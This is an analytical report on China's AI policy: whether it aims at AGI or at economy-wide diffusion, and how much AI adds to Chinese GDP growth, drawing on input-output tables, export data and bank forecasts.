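Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, is the best-known advocate of this view. In his testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computers, to improve many industries and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. On a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but AGI is not their overriding goal.

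Chan relies partly on government programmes and partly on the behaviour of Chinese companies, which work on making models cheaper to run, give many of them away, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. The programmes are good evidence of official aims, but the companies' behaviour is weaker evidence because they have commercial reasons for all of it. Graylin points out that Alibaba opened its models to attract cloud customers, while DeepSeek did so to attract researchers.

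Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School and Hao Chen of Harvard Kennedy School make a similar argument in an April 2026 working paper, calling China's strategy "diffusion-forward". In their account, the American approach reflects a service economy, private capital and a fixation on AGI, while China applies AI to the manufacturing it already does well. Their evidence includes the government's many investment funds and a case study of UBTECH, a Shenzhen humanoid robot maker that expanded with a city government's help.

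The case study shows that a local government will pay to put AI into factories, but it is not evidence that national leaders have no interest in AGI, and Chen does not claim that it is. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he rejects the idea that AGI and diffusion are alternatives. A factory robot has to measure distances, predict how objects will move and avoid accidents, which models trained on text do poorly. Better models would therefore help diffusion, so even a government that cared only about factories would have reason to fund advanced research.

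In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The lack of any sign is stronger evidence than the wording of a plan, because a project that large would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide. A smaller research programme would be easier to miss.

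They also argue that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Chan, partly agrees. He thinks American politicians often use the race to justify policies they already wanted. But he thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in China than in the United States. That view fits poorly with the claim that only Americans are racing.

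A bigger problem is that these arguments often compare American companies with the Chinese government. OpenAI says its mission is to develop AGI for everyone's benefit, but the White House's Action Plan never uses the term AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found the Trump administration more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor. In China, DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive have talked about achieving AGI, and the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have described it as their mission, according to American Affairs.

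Much of the difference disappears if we compare companies with companies and governments with governments. American companies still have more money and computing power. The US government says openly that it wants the most powerful models, while the Chinese government says more about using them.

### What China's documents say about AGI

The absence of AGI from the AI Plus Opinions received a lot of attention in Washington, where some commentators suspected a secret Chinese effort to reach it first. Trivium China took the omission as a sign that China's real race was against its demographic and economic problems. It acknowledged that DeepSeek was openly pursuing AGI, that several state-backed institutions had projects on advanced models, and that military research was very likely. Its narrower claim was that national policy put diffusion ahead of an uncertain attempt to dominate AGI.

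Trivium also warned that a policy on AGI might follow, because Chinese officials tend to copy global fashions in technology. After Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg promoted the metaverse (a set of virtual worlds), Chinese authorities adopted the word within a year. Their metaverse policies were mostly about industrial uses of virtual reality and had little to do with beating the United States.

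The phrase appeared in the Five-Year Plan seven months later. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, notes that the Politburo had briefly mentioned AGI in 2023.

The phrase may not mean AGI in the American sense. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task but need not match people at most of them. EUCLERA's translators chose "general AI", which could mean either.

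Readers of the online forum LessWrong made two reasonable and compatible points in a discussion of *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. One noted that the term translated as "AGI" had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" might be the better translation. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than those earlier documents because it affects which provincial leaders win promotion.

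Whatever the term means, the government has committed itself to little. It promises to explore "pathways" towards general AI in half a sentence, after a list of other technologies, and sets no deadline, budget or target. The plural suggests that officials have not chosen a method. Moonshot and Zhipu hope to reach AGI by making language models larger. Others in China think AI will have to learn from the physical world, through robots and self-driving cars, an approach called embodied AI. American Affairs concludes that the central government is supporting several approaches without having settled on one. It adds that there are new reasons to think Party officials take superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) seriously.

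The state's motives are particularly hard to separate in embodied AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that success in this field could help China's sluggish economy and ageing society, strengthen its armed forces and put it ahead in the race to AGI. A province that pays for a robotics laboratory may therefore be serving all of these aims without its officials having to decide which matters most.

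The March phrase weakens any argument that relies on Chinese policy not mentioning AGI. It does not overturn the view that China puts diffusion first, because AI Plus has targets and named agencies and general AI has neither.

### Choice or necessity

China's emphasis on using AI could be a consequence of its shortage of advanced chips. A country that cannot train the largest models has good reason to play down the importance of training them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, and Chinese AI companies also have much less money than their American competitors. Chan gives these limits as one reason for China's approach, alongside government policy.

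The timing of Chinese policy helps somewhat to decide between these explanations. The government presented AI as a way to raise productivity in its 2017 plan, and Xi Jinping did so in 2018, years before the chip controls, so the idea did not begin as an excuse. But the emphasis has grown since the controls. AI Safety in China observes that the previous Five-Year Plan, from 2021, treated AI mainly as a field of scientific research, whereas the new one is about putting it to productive use. ChatGPT also appeared in late 2022, and the models that followed were useful to far more businesses, so the policy might have changed even without the controls.

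Beijing's policy on chip imports is a better test. After the United States relaxed its controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Graylin reports that China had apparently bought none by spring 2026. A government that expected AGI within a year or two and was determined to build it first would probably have bought as many as it could.

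But this decision also suggests that China cares about more than growth. Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's best, and Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced machines, so they waste more of what they make and each chip costs more. China's leaders accepted weaker, more expensive chips for the sake of independence. Chan compares the effort to build a domestic chip supply chain to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and in the Five-Year Plan the government promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls.

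Chip independence may benefit China later. Chinese suppliers had about 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan quotes. Chen puts their share at nearly half, up from less than a tenth before the 2022 controls. If their chips improve, China will have a large new industry and be less vulnerable to sanctions. In the meantime, some of the growth that AI might have brought will be delayed.

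A shortage of chips probably explains the efficiency of Chinese models better than it explains AI Plus. A laboratory with fewer chips has to get more out of each one. But the economic reasons for AI Plus, which are a shrinking workforce and a declining property sector, would be just as strong if China had all the chips it wanted. With more chips, China would probably put more money into the largest models and keep AI Plus as well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes the existing strategy as a "dual-track" effort to develop advanced models and spread AI through the economy at the same time.

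### Europe's worry about dependence

European governments worry more than Washington or Beijing about whose AI to use. At the Munich Security Conference in 2026, Edelman mainly heard European anxiety about relying on American technology companies. Officials feared that the United States might one day cut off a service their own companies had come to depend on. American talk of "dominance" adds to this fear. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees a tension between that goal and the White House's wish for allies to build on American technology. The Commerce Department showed that the fear was plausible in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its best models at short notice.

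Chinese models could partly reduce Europe's dependence on American AI. Many are open-weight, which means that anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers, and nobody in Beijing or Washington can then switch it off. They are also cheap. But Europeans worry about hidden security risks in Chinese technology, and they do not want to repeat their argument over Chinese equipment in mobile phone networks.

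A European manufacturer may gain about as much from AI whichever country's model it uses. A system that reduces waste by 5% is worth the same to the factory wherever it was built. The choice of model does affect where the fees go, how likely the service is to stop, and how much the company can adapt the model to its needs. Europe's growth from using AI therefore does not depend on building the best models itself, though its bargaining position might.

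Some European institutions also see Chinese policy as a direct commercial threat. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the Five-Year Plan as a programme for economic growth and geopolitical leverage, and urges American and EU decision-makers to treat it as a warning. If AI makes Chinese factories cheaper to run, it will affect European competitors whether or not China ever builds the world's best model.

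### How far to trust the wording

Experts disagree about how much attention China's latest five-year plan gives AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese developers are doing. According to AI Safety in China, the government has clearly given AI a higher place than in the previous plan. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin research institute MERICS shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati expected a big bet on AI and "a lot of hype".

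Counts of how often the plan mentions AI are inconclusive. AI Safety in China counts 30 mentions, while American Affairs counts more than 50, nearly five times as many as in the 2021 plan. The totals probably differ because Chinese officials use many related terms, such as "intelligent agents", "embodied intelligence" and "AI+", and the two publications counted different ones. The increase since 2021 is more informative than either total if American Affairs counted both plans the same way.

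Comparisons across languages are harder still. In the opening sentence of the AI Plus Opinions, the State Council hopes for a revolutionary leap in *shengchanli*. CSET translated the word as "productive forces", a Marxist term, and Trivium translated it as "productivity". A search for "productivity" would find this sentence in only one of the two translations. A sound comparison would require original texts, documents of the same type, and several people classifying the passages separately to see whether they agreed.

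Even then, the results would describe only what governments choose to publish. The State Council wrote the Opinions to tell ministries and provinces what to promote, and it had good reason not to discuss secret research there. The White House wrote partly for voters, companies and Congress, and Americans respond well to talk of a contest with a foreign rival. Neither government was trying to give outsiders a balanced account of its motives.

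Published plans are better evidence of what officials have to do than of which aims leaders put first, because a plan can promise growth, security and independence all at once. The H200 decision is better evidence of leaders' priorities, because Beijing had to choose between better computing now and a stronger chip industry later.

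## National accounts: how AI compares in size with property

The national accounts, the statistics behind GDP, show that AI is not yet large enough to replace property. AI makes up roughly 1% of China's economy, and property lost about five times that share between 2023 and 2025 alone. AI has added more to growth in 2026, but mainly because foreign companies are buying Chinese electronics for their data centres, which does not mean that Chinese firms are becoming more productive.

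### Three ways to measure an industry

An input-output table is a grid that records what each industry buys from every other. The steel row lists steel's customers, and the steel column lists what steelmakers buy. Economists use these tables to trace how a fall in home sales affects cement works and steel mills.

Suppose a builder sells a home for 100 yuan after buying cement for 20 yuan and steel for 40 yuan. The steel mill imports ore for 10 yuan, and the cement works buys nothing.

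| | Sales | Purchases | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement works | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Steel mill | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Builder | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 70 | 90 |

Total output is the sum of all domestic sales, 160 yuan. It counts the cement and steel twice, once when the builder buys them and again in the price of the home. Final demand is what the buyer of the finished product pays, 100 yuan. Value added is each firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. It totals 90 yuan, because the other 10 yuan of final demand went to a foreign mine.

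GDP counts only value added, which the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter and First Half* defines as the sum of wages, net taxes on production, depreciation and business surplus. Statisticians can also calculate GDP from spending, by adding consumption, investment and net exports.

Estimates of the same industry often disagree simply because they use different measures.

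### Rhodium's comparison of old and new industries

Tian, Wright and Feng (2026) of Rhodium Group, an American research firm, used China's official input-output table for 2023 to examine whether new industries were growing fast enough to replace old ones. In *China's “New” Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*, they estimate that the older sectors fell from about 23% of GDP in 2023 to 17% in 2025, while the newer ones rose from 5.5% to 6.3%. The table below gives their totals in billions of yuan, along with changes and shares calculated from those totals.

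| | 2023 | 2025 | Change | Share of GDP, 2023 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property and home building | 21,091 | 15,455 | −5,636 | 16.2% | 11.0% |
| Traditional infrastructure | 5,272 | 5,202 | −70 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Petrol and diesel vehicles | 2,931 | 2,574 | −357 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| **All older sectors** | 29,293 | 23,231 | −6,062 | 22.5% | 16.6% |
| AI | 790 | 1,264 | +474 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
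| Robotics | 201 | 329 | +128 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Electric vehicles, batteries, solar and power construction | 6,222 | 7,189 | +967 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| **All newer sectors** | 7,213 | 8,781 | +1,568 | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Property accounted for 93% of the older sectors' loss. AI output and investment grew by 474 billion yuan over the two years, while property shrank by 5,636 billion yuan, about twelve times as much.

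Averaged over the two years, AI's rise was equal to roughly 0.18% of 2023 GDP (130,097 billion yuan) a year, and property's fall to about 2.2%. Both figures are in current prices and neither is strictly value added, so they indicate scale rather than exact contributions to official growth.

AI is growing by about 26% a year in this table. At that pace, its yearly increase would not match property's average yearly loss in 2023–25 until around 2035. But AI's increase does not have to become that large, because property cannot go on shrinking so fast for another decade, and once it stops shrinking it no longer subtracts from growth, however small it has become.

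Tian and colleagues also calculate how much the new industries would have to expand for the economy to grow 5% a year. They assume that investment would have to supply at least two percentage points of that growth. Even if no old sector shrank further, the new sectors other than electric vehicles would then have to expand roughly sevenfold in five years. In 2026 alone they would need about 2.8 trillion yuan of investment on top of the previous year's 2.3 trillion. Tian and colleagues think AI or robotics might grow that fast for a year or two, but not all the new industries together.

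That calculation is a good argument against replacing one investment boom with another, but it is weaker as a forecast of GDP, because growth could come from exports, household spending or higher productivity instead. Tian and colleagues expected China to rely more on exports, as it did in 2026.

### Why the ratio is uncertain

The headline finding is that the old industries' decline was "around six times" the new industries' gain, but the totals in the table give different ratios. The ratio is 3.9 in yuan (6,062 divided by 1,568) and about 8 in points of GDP (a fall of 5.9 divided by a rise of 0.7).

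Both calculations are correct. GDP in yuan grew by 7.8% over the two years, so an industry had to grow by 7.8% to keep its share. The new industries needed 559 billion yuan of extra output to keep theirs, so only about 1,009 billion of their gain went towards raising it. The old industries lost 6,062 billion yuan of output when they needed to gain 2,271 billion to keep their share, a shortfall of 8,333 billion. Leaving AI and robotics out of the gain does give a ratio of 6.3, but that may be a coincidence.

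One industry's decline can also change the result substantially. Solar output and investment fell by 505 billion yuan, more than the whole rise in AI. Without solar, the new industries would have gained 2,073 billion yuan and the ratio in yuan would be 2.9. The safe conclusion is that the old sectors lost several times what the new ones gained.

The AI figures are among the weaker ones in the study. The 2023 input-output table has new detail on electric vehicles, batteries and electricity, but not on AI or robots. Rhodium therefore took AI output figures from the industry ministry, a government research academy and trade associations, and estimated chip companies' investment from the accounts of listed firms. Rhodium Group's *Methodology of Output Calculations* notes that imported AI chips were not deducted, which makes AI's contribution look larger than it was. Rhodium also projected the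 2025 figures from part of the year.

The rows also measure different things. The property row is final demand, the vehicle row is total output, and the AI row combines output with investment. The property row omits commercial buildings, so it probably understates the sector's size. Rogoff and Yang put real estate and infrastructure at nearly a third of the economy in 2021 because they included more kinds of construction.

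The two lists do not cover the whole economy either. Official GDP rose by about 10 trillion yuan over the two years, although the old industries lost 6 trillion and the new ones gained less than 2 trillion. Very roughly, then, everything else must have grown by more than 14 trillion, which could include health care, retailing and other exports. Tian and colleagues instead infer that China has overstated its growth, because they see no other source of investment that could have made up for the decline in property.

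Estimates of an industry's contribution to growth depend heavily on the method. Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth* calculates that the economy would have grown 3.5% in 2025 without clean-energy industries, instead of 5.0%, which puts their contribution at 1.5 percentage points. In Rhodium's table, electric vehicles, batteries, solar and power construction together add less than 0.4 points a year. Carbon Brief counts a wider set of industries and does not subtract property's losses, but a fourfold gap between estimates for overlapping industries is still a reason to be cautious about any single number for AI.

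### Falling prices shrink an industry on paper

Falling prices explain part of the solar result. Solar manufacturers produced more in 2025 than in 2023, but the value of their output fell 38% because prices collapsed. Battery makers more than doubled the quantity they produced, yet the value rose only 25%, which implies that the average price fell by more than 37.5%.

The government's growth target is for real GDP, which removes changes in price. A factory that makes twice as many identical batteries has doubled its real output even if it earns little more from them. Rhodium's shares are in current prices, so they understate how much the new industries add to real growth. But they are a better guide to whether those industries can pay wages, taxes and debts, which they must also do to replace property.

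AI services have the same problem in a more extreme form, because a user may benefit greatly from a free model that adds almost nothing to measured output. According to Citi's *China Second-Half Outlook* (2026), daily use of AI models in China rose from 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. In Rhodium's table, the value of AI software output rose only 51% from 2023 to 2025. The periods differ, but developers give so much away or sell it so cheaply that revenue can't be expected to keep pace with usage.

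In 2026, by contrast, AI hardware prices rose because world demand for chips and memory exceeded supply. The value of what China's electronics makers sold therefore grew faster than the quantity. A repeat of Rhodium's study for 2026 would probably show a sharp jump in AI's share of GDP, partly because of these higher prices.

### What AI adds to growth now

The most useful published estimate for 2025 and 2026 is from Lu Zhe, chief economist at the Chinese broker Soochow Securities. In 第一财经's *AI如何拉动中国经济？* (2026), he puts AI's contribution at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year, using two methods.

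Lu Zhe takes the first method from estimates for the United States. He adds together the contributions of AI investment and AI imports. The contribution of imports is negative because spending on foreign chips does not count towards China's GDP. This gives a total of about 0.3 percentage points for 2025. By April 2026 AI had added about 0.1 points, and he expected about 0.3 for the full year.

The method suits the United States, which buys much of its AI hardware abroad, but it works less well for China because it leaves out exports. If a Chinese company imports chips, builds them into a server and sells the server to an American customer, the formula can subtract the chips without adding the server.

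His second method uses the 2023 input-output table. The underlying idea is that an industry's output has to meet both final demand and the needs of other industries. In the usual notation:

x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here f is final demand for each product, x is the total output needed to supply it, A lists how much of each input goes into one yuan of each product, and I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number one. In the example above, final demand of 100 yuan for a home required total output of 160 yuan, so the multiplier was 1.6. For AI-related industries, Lu Zhe finds a multiplier of 2.07. Combining this with the AI industry's growth, he gets 0.4 points for 2025. For 2026, he assumes the core industry grows 20% to 30% and gets 0.4 to 0.5 points.

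The result depends on whether the 2.07 multiplies sales or value added. The home sold for 100 yuan generated 160 yuan of output but only 90 yuan of GDP, so multiplying sales by 1.6 would greatly overstate its contribution to GDP. One could instead divide the whole chain's value added, 90 yuan, by the builder's 40 yuan, and multiply the builder's value added by that ratio. If Lu Zhe applied his multiplier to the AI industry's sales, his 0.4 is too high.

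Dividing 0.4 by 2.07 gives about 0.19 points, almost the same as the 0.18 from Rhodium's table. The two studies may define AI differently, so the match could be partly luck. But they seem to agree on how fast the AI industry itself is growing, and to differ on how much of its suppliers' growth to attribute to it.

Lu Ting, chief China economist at the Japanese bank Nomura, reaches a similar figure by looking at investment. In his Caixin commentary, *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026), he expects spending on computing, data centres and the related power grids to reach about 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026 and add roughly 0.3 percentage points to growth. He puts property at about 6% of GDP now, down from 14.5% at its peak, on a narrower measure than Rhodium's. An AI-generated digest on Caixin's website gives the main numbers.

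Spending of 1.2 trillion yuan is nearly 0.9% of GDP, but only the increase over the previous year counts towards growth. To add 0.3 percentage points to growth, spending has to rise by about 420 billion yuan. If it then stayed at 1.2 trillion in 2027, it would add nothing to growth, even though China would be building just as many data centres. Home building lifted growth for so long partly because it kept expanding from a very large base.

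### The comparison with American investment

Lu Ting told a Beijing briefing that China's AI investment is only about a third of America's, relative to the size of each economy (Ji 2026, *AI has boosted the US economy*). He blames Chinese companies' weaker access to capital and to foreign chips.

Lu Zhe estimates that AI supplied less than 10% of China's growth in 2025 and 2026, compared with 15% to 20% of America's. He attributes the gap partly to Chinese developers' focus on getting more from each unit of computing power. He thinks this focus will help China later, when efficient models spread, and that the United States may have overbuilt. The investment figures do not show how much of the gap comes from strategy and how much from the shortage of chips.

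Estimates for the United States are no more certain than those for China. Capital Economics' *AI now a key driver of growth* attributes about a third of American growth over the past year to AI, roughly twice the share Lu Zhe estimates.

### The official figures for 2026

China's statistics bureau has not quantified AI's contribution to GDP growth. At the bureau's briefing on 19 October 2026, spokesperson Wang Guanhua called AI a new engine of growth and listed industries that were expanding quickly. Liu (2026), in *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth*, reports most of Wang's figures, and 中金在线's *AI动能有多强？* (2026) adds others from the bureau and from customs. All the figures compare the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025.

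| Area | Measure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Integrated circuits | 23.3% |
| Output | Industrial robots | 29.1% |
| Services | Value added in telecoms, software and IT services | 10.4% |
| Investment | Electronic circuit manufacturing | 58.7% |
| Investment | Information services | 20.2% |
| Investment | Integrated circuit manufacturing | 14.2% |
| Exports | Integrated circuits | 99.1% |
| Exports | Electronic components | 70.0% |
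| Exports | Electrical wires and cables | 25.3% |

Makers of digital products also accounted for more than a third of the growth in industrial value added among larger companies. This is the most informative of the official figures because it measures a contribution rather than a growth rate, and a tiny industry can double in size without noticeably affecting GDP.

But "digital" covers far more than AI. Digital manufacturing includes ordinary phones, televisions and computers, and the services line includes phone companies and accounting software. If such services made up 5% of GDP, growth of 10.4% would add about half a point to GDP growth, but some of that would come from sales such as new household broadband contracts. The core digital industries in the Five-Year Plan were 10.5% of GDP in 2024, more than ten times AI's share in Rhodium's table.

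AI's contribution to growth looks much larger in forecasts that count all digital technologies. The investment firm KKR expected digital technologies to add 2.6 percentage points to growth in 2026 and property to subtract 1.2, according to a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Digital industries would then more than offset the loss from property. Lu Zhe's estimate for AI alone is at most a fifth as large, and would offset less than half of that loss.

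Some figures for AI are too large to be right. Calcalist's *The AI boom is giving China's economy a powerful new boost* (2026) reports that Chinese economists put the AI sector at about 17% of GDP. That is larger than Rhodium's estimate for property and far larger than any count of the AI industry itself. Citi gives the same percentage for high-tech industry's share of industrial output, so someone may have confused the two.

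### Exports of AI hardware

AI has mattered more in 2026 mainly because of exports. AI-related goods, which Citi defines to include semiconductors, power equipment and consumer electronics, made up 20.3% of China's exports in 2025. Exports of these goods rose 34.8% by value in the first five months of 2026, contributing 6.8 percentage points to total export growth.

Lu Zhe's figures, which cover a shorter period, are similar. Exports of AI-related products rose 36.9% in the first four months, to 1.53 trillion yuan, according to Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026), an English version of his article. That is an increase of about 414 billion yuan, or roughly 0.9% of four months' GDP. According to Calcalist, AI-related exports contributed 1.1 percentage points to nominal growth over the same period, up from 0.4 in 2025.

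These are gross figures, which include imported parts. China still imports most of its high-end chips, and Citi expects total imports to grow 22% in 2026 and exports 13%. The customs authorities report that trade in robots, electronic components, computer parts and electrical equipment grew 58.9% and exceeded 10 trillion yuan in nine months. That total is a poor guide to GDP because it adds imports to exports, so a chip that is imported and then exported inside a server is counted twice.

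Higher prices explain much of the boom. The value of integrated circuit exports almost doubled, while the number of circuits Chinese factories produced rose 23.3%. Lu Ting thinks the main cause of the surge in AI exports is a worldwide shortage, though factories may have sold more of their output abroad or made more valuable chips. Haver Analytics says some American and other buyers may also have ordered early to avoid expected tariff increases.

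Capital Economics has one of the highest estimates of AI's role, attributing more than half of China's growth from the first quarter of 2026 to the second directly or indirectly to AI. This contradicts Lu Zhe less than it seems to, because an economy grows only a little in three months. If it grew by 0.8% in a quarter, half would be 0.4 percentage points. And when other industries are stagnant, any industry that is still growing supplies a large share of the total.

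By November, Chinese economists were stressing AI more than they had in the summer. Lu Zhe wrote in his outlook for 2027, published by Caixin, that growth in 2026 had depended heavily on exports driven by the AI industry. *承压前行，稳中蓄势*, by Luo Zhiheng and Ma Jiajin (2026), names exports and the AI supply chain as the economy's main supports. They expect real growth of 4.6% and nominal growth of 5.7% for the year, and attribute much of the rise in prices to more expensive energy and AI hardware. *毕马威：中国AI产业成为经济修复的关键驱动力* (2026), from 东方财富网, reports that the accounting firm KPMG called the AI industry a key driver of the third-quarter recovery.

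AI's contribution in 2026 is therefore probably above the 0.3 points that Lu Zhe's first method gives, since that method leaves out exports. It is probably well below the 0.9 or 1.1 points calculated from gross exports, since those figures include price increases and the value of imported parts. A more precise estimate would require measuring how much value Chinese firms add to each AI product they export.

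Much of this growth depends on decisions in other countries. Calcalist estimates that about a quarter of American AI investment goes to foreign companies, mostly in Asia. If American companies build fewer data centres, Chinese cable and component makers will lose orders, however well AI Plus is going at home. In July, Goldman Sachs economists warned that the contribution of AI industries might gradually fall, according to TechNews 科技新報's *高盛：AI 產業難支撐中國經濟增速* (2026). *高盛：2027年中国经济三大支撑因素显现，超配银行等五大板块* (周, 2026) reports that in November they forecast real export growth would slow from 8.5% in 2026 to 6% in 2027. They also expect property to reduce growth by less, which may help the economy as much as another good year for AI.

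A Chinese factory can make cables for an American data centre without using any AI itself. Growth in such exports shows that China is good at manufacturing electronics, but it gives almost no evidence about whether AI diffusion is working.

### Gains that appear in other industries' accounts

Optimists reply that the AI industry's size is the wrong thing to measure. Electricity companies are a small part of any modern economy, but most other businesses would stop without them. *人工智能对经济的双维影响* (Luo, 2026) separates AI's effect on demand, through investment and purchases, from its effect on productivity. Wang Jiaqiang of the Bank of China Research Institute made the same distinction at the time of the October briefing. He expects AI to raise demand in the short run through data centres, and total factor productivity in the long run as it spreads through other industries.

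Rhodium's table does leave out most of what users gain from AI, as do the government's 2017 targets. The input-output multiplier leaves out these gains too, because it assumes that each industry needs the same inputs per unit of output as in 2023, such as coal per tonne of steel, and productivity growth consists of changes in those requirements.

Such savings may not raise GDP straight away. The steelworks from earlier pays 2 million yuan for software and saves 10 million yuan of coal, so the software company adds 2 million yuan of value and the steelworks adds 8 million. But if the coal comes from a Chinese mine that cannot find another buyer, the mine loses 10 million, and GDP does not rise until the miners and their equipment produce something else. If the coal was imported, GDP rises by 10 million at once.

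Weak demand in China makes the optimists' case harder, because freed workers and machines find other uses more quickly when companies are hiring and customers are spending. Luo and Ma see only limited benefits so far from the new industries for other sectors' profits, jobs or household incomes, and Citi expects the gains in 2026 to remain isolated. These observations mostly concern where the boom's money has gone, so they do not rule out efficiency gains inside firms. But gains large enough to replace property as a source of growth should eventually raise someone's income.

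The productivity gains from AI would not have to be large in any one firm. If AI made the rest of the economy 0.5% more productive each year, it would add about half a percentage point to growth, well over twice the direct contribution in Rhodium's table. Such an effect is conceivable, since the statistics bureau says more than a third of large manufacturers use AI in important parts of their business. Capital Economics has a high estimate of AI's current role but thinks most of the productivity gains are still to come.

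China's national accounts may be too uncertain to show an effect of that size when it arrives. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) estimates that the economy grew only 2.5% to 3.0% in 2025, not the official 5.0%, and Capital Economics' activity index also runs below the official rate. If Rhodium is right, Lu Zhe's 0.3 to 0.5 points would be 10% to 20% of China's growth rather than 6% to 10%. The gap between Rhodium's estimate and the official rate is at least two points, which is at least four times Lu's highest estimate of AI's contribution.

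## Forecasts of the growth AI will add

Most forecasts for China imply that AI will add between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points a year to growth over the next decade or more. Forecasters have to guess how much work AI can do, how much it saves on that work, and how quickly firms adopt it. The best-known forecasts date from 2024 and 2025, before AI agents could do much work on their own, so they probably underestimate how much work AI can do, though they may not underestimate how quickly firms will adopt it.

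The far larger figure that some sources give, 3.5 percentage points by 2035, is almost certainly a misreading of a forecast that output will be 3.5% higher.

### How a task-based forecast works

Economists often start with the tasks that people do at work and estimate which of them AI could take over. Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work a week. AI can help with 20 of those hours and cuts the time they take by 40%, which saves 8 hours. If the staff spend those 8 hours on equally useful work, the company produces about 8% more. (The exact gain is 8.7%, because 92 hours now produce what 100 did, but the simpler sum is close enough.)

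long-run gain in output ≈ share of work AI can do × saving on that work

The economy gets the whole 8% only when every firm that will ever adopt AI has done so. The gain in a single year depends on how much of that adoption happens in the year:

growth added in a year ≈ long-run gain × share of eventual adoption in that year

If full adoption of AI would raise output by 8%, and 3% of that adoption happens this year, AI adds 8% × 3% = 0.24 percentage points to this year's growth. At that pace adoption would take 33 years, but new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In a year with 10% of the adoption, AI would add 0.8 points. Once adoption is complete, AI adds nothing more to growth, although output stays 8% higher than it would have been without AI.

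The forecasting firm Oxford Economics estimates in *How GenAI will change the world economy* that generative AI could raise American GDP by 1.8% to 4% by 2032, depending on how fast it spreads.

The method also assumes that people whose work AI takes over find other work. The American investment bank Goldman Sachs states this assumption and adds that there must be enough capital to support the extra production.

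The formula also leaves out demand, which may not keep up with what the economy can produce. The Australian bank ANZ made this point about China in March 2025. It decided that one or two breakthroughs were not enough to raise its forecast for Chinese GDP.

### Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that AI could eventually automate about 25% of work tasks in advanced economies and 10–20% in emerging ones. They expected AI to add only 0.1 percentage points to China's growth by 2030. In February 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that seemed cheap to develop, Goldman raised this forecast to 0.2–0.3 points. It now expected more than 30% of eventual adoption to happen by 2030, instead of the 10–20% it had forecast before, and full adoption within 15 years.

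At the same time, Goldman cut its estimate of the long-run gain from 9% of GDP to 8%, after looking at Chinese employment in more detail. So it now expects China to get a slightly smaller gain than before, but sooner. The equivalent long-run figure for the United States is 15%. Goldman left its forecast for actual GDP growth unchanged because the path of AI was so uncertain.

The simple formula gives about twice Goldman's own figure for 2030. If China gets 30% of an 8% gain by then, output will be 2.4% higher, which is nearly half a percentage point a year over five years. One likely reason for the gap is that firms adopt a technology before they learn to profit from it. Goldman notes that gains from electric motors and personal computers showed up in national productivity figures only when about half of the affected businesses were using them.

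Another possible reason is that Goldman avoids counting the same growth twice. Its forecasts already include some technological progress, and AI may supply part of that progress rather than add to it. For the United States, for example, Goldman calculated that AI could raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year during a decade of wide adoption. But it raised its growth forecast by only 0.1 points for 2027 and 0.4 points for 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023).

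Other economists disagree even about the larger number. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a forecast of 1.5 points from Goldman in March 2023 and one of 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in May 2023.

*AI in China* (2025), from Morgan Stanley, another American investment bank, also forecasts that AI will add 0.2 to 0.3 points in China, but in each of the next two to three years and mainly because companies will be building data centres and buying equipment. Higher productivity is expected later. Goldman's figure is for productivity around 2030, so the two forecasts do not confirm each other, and both could be right.

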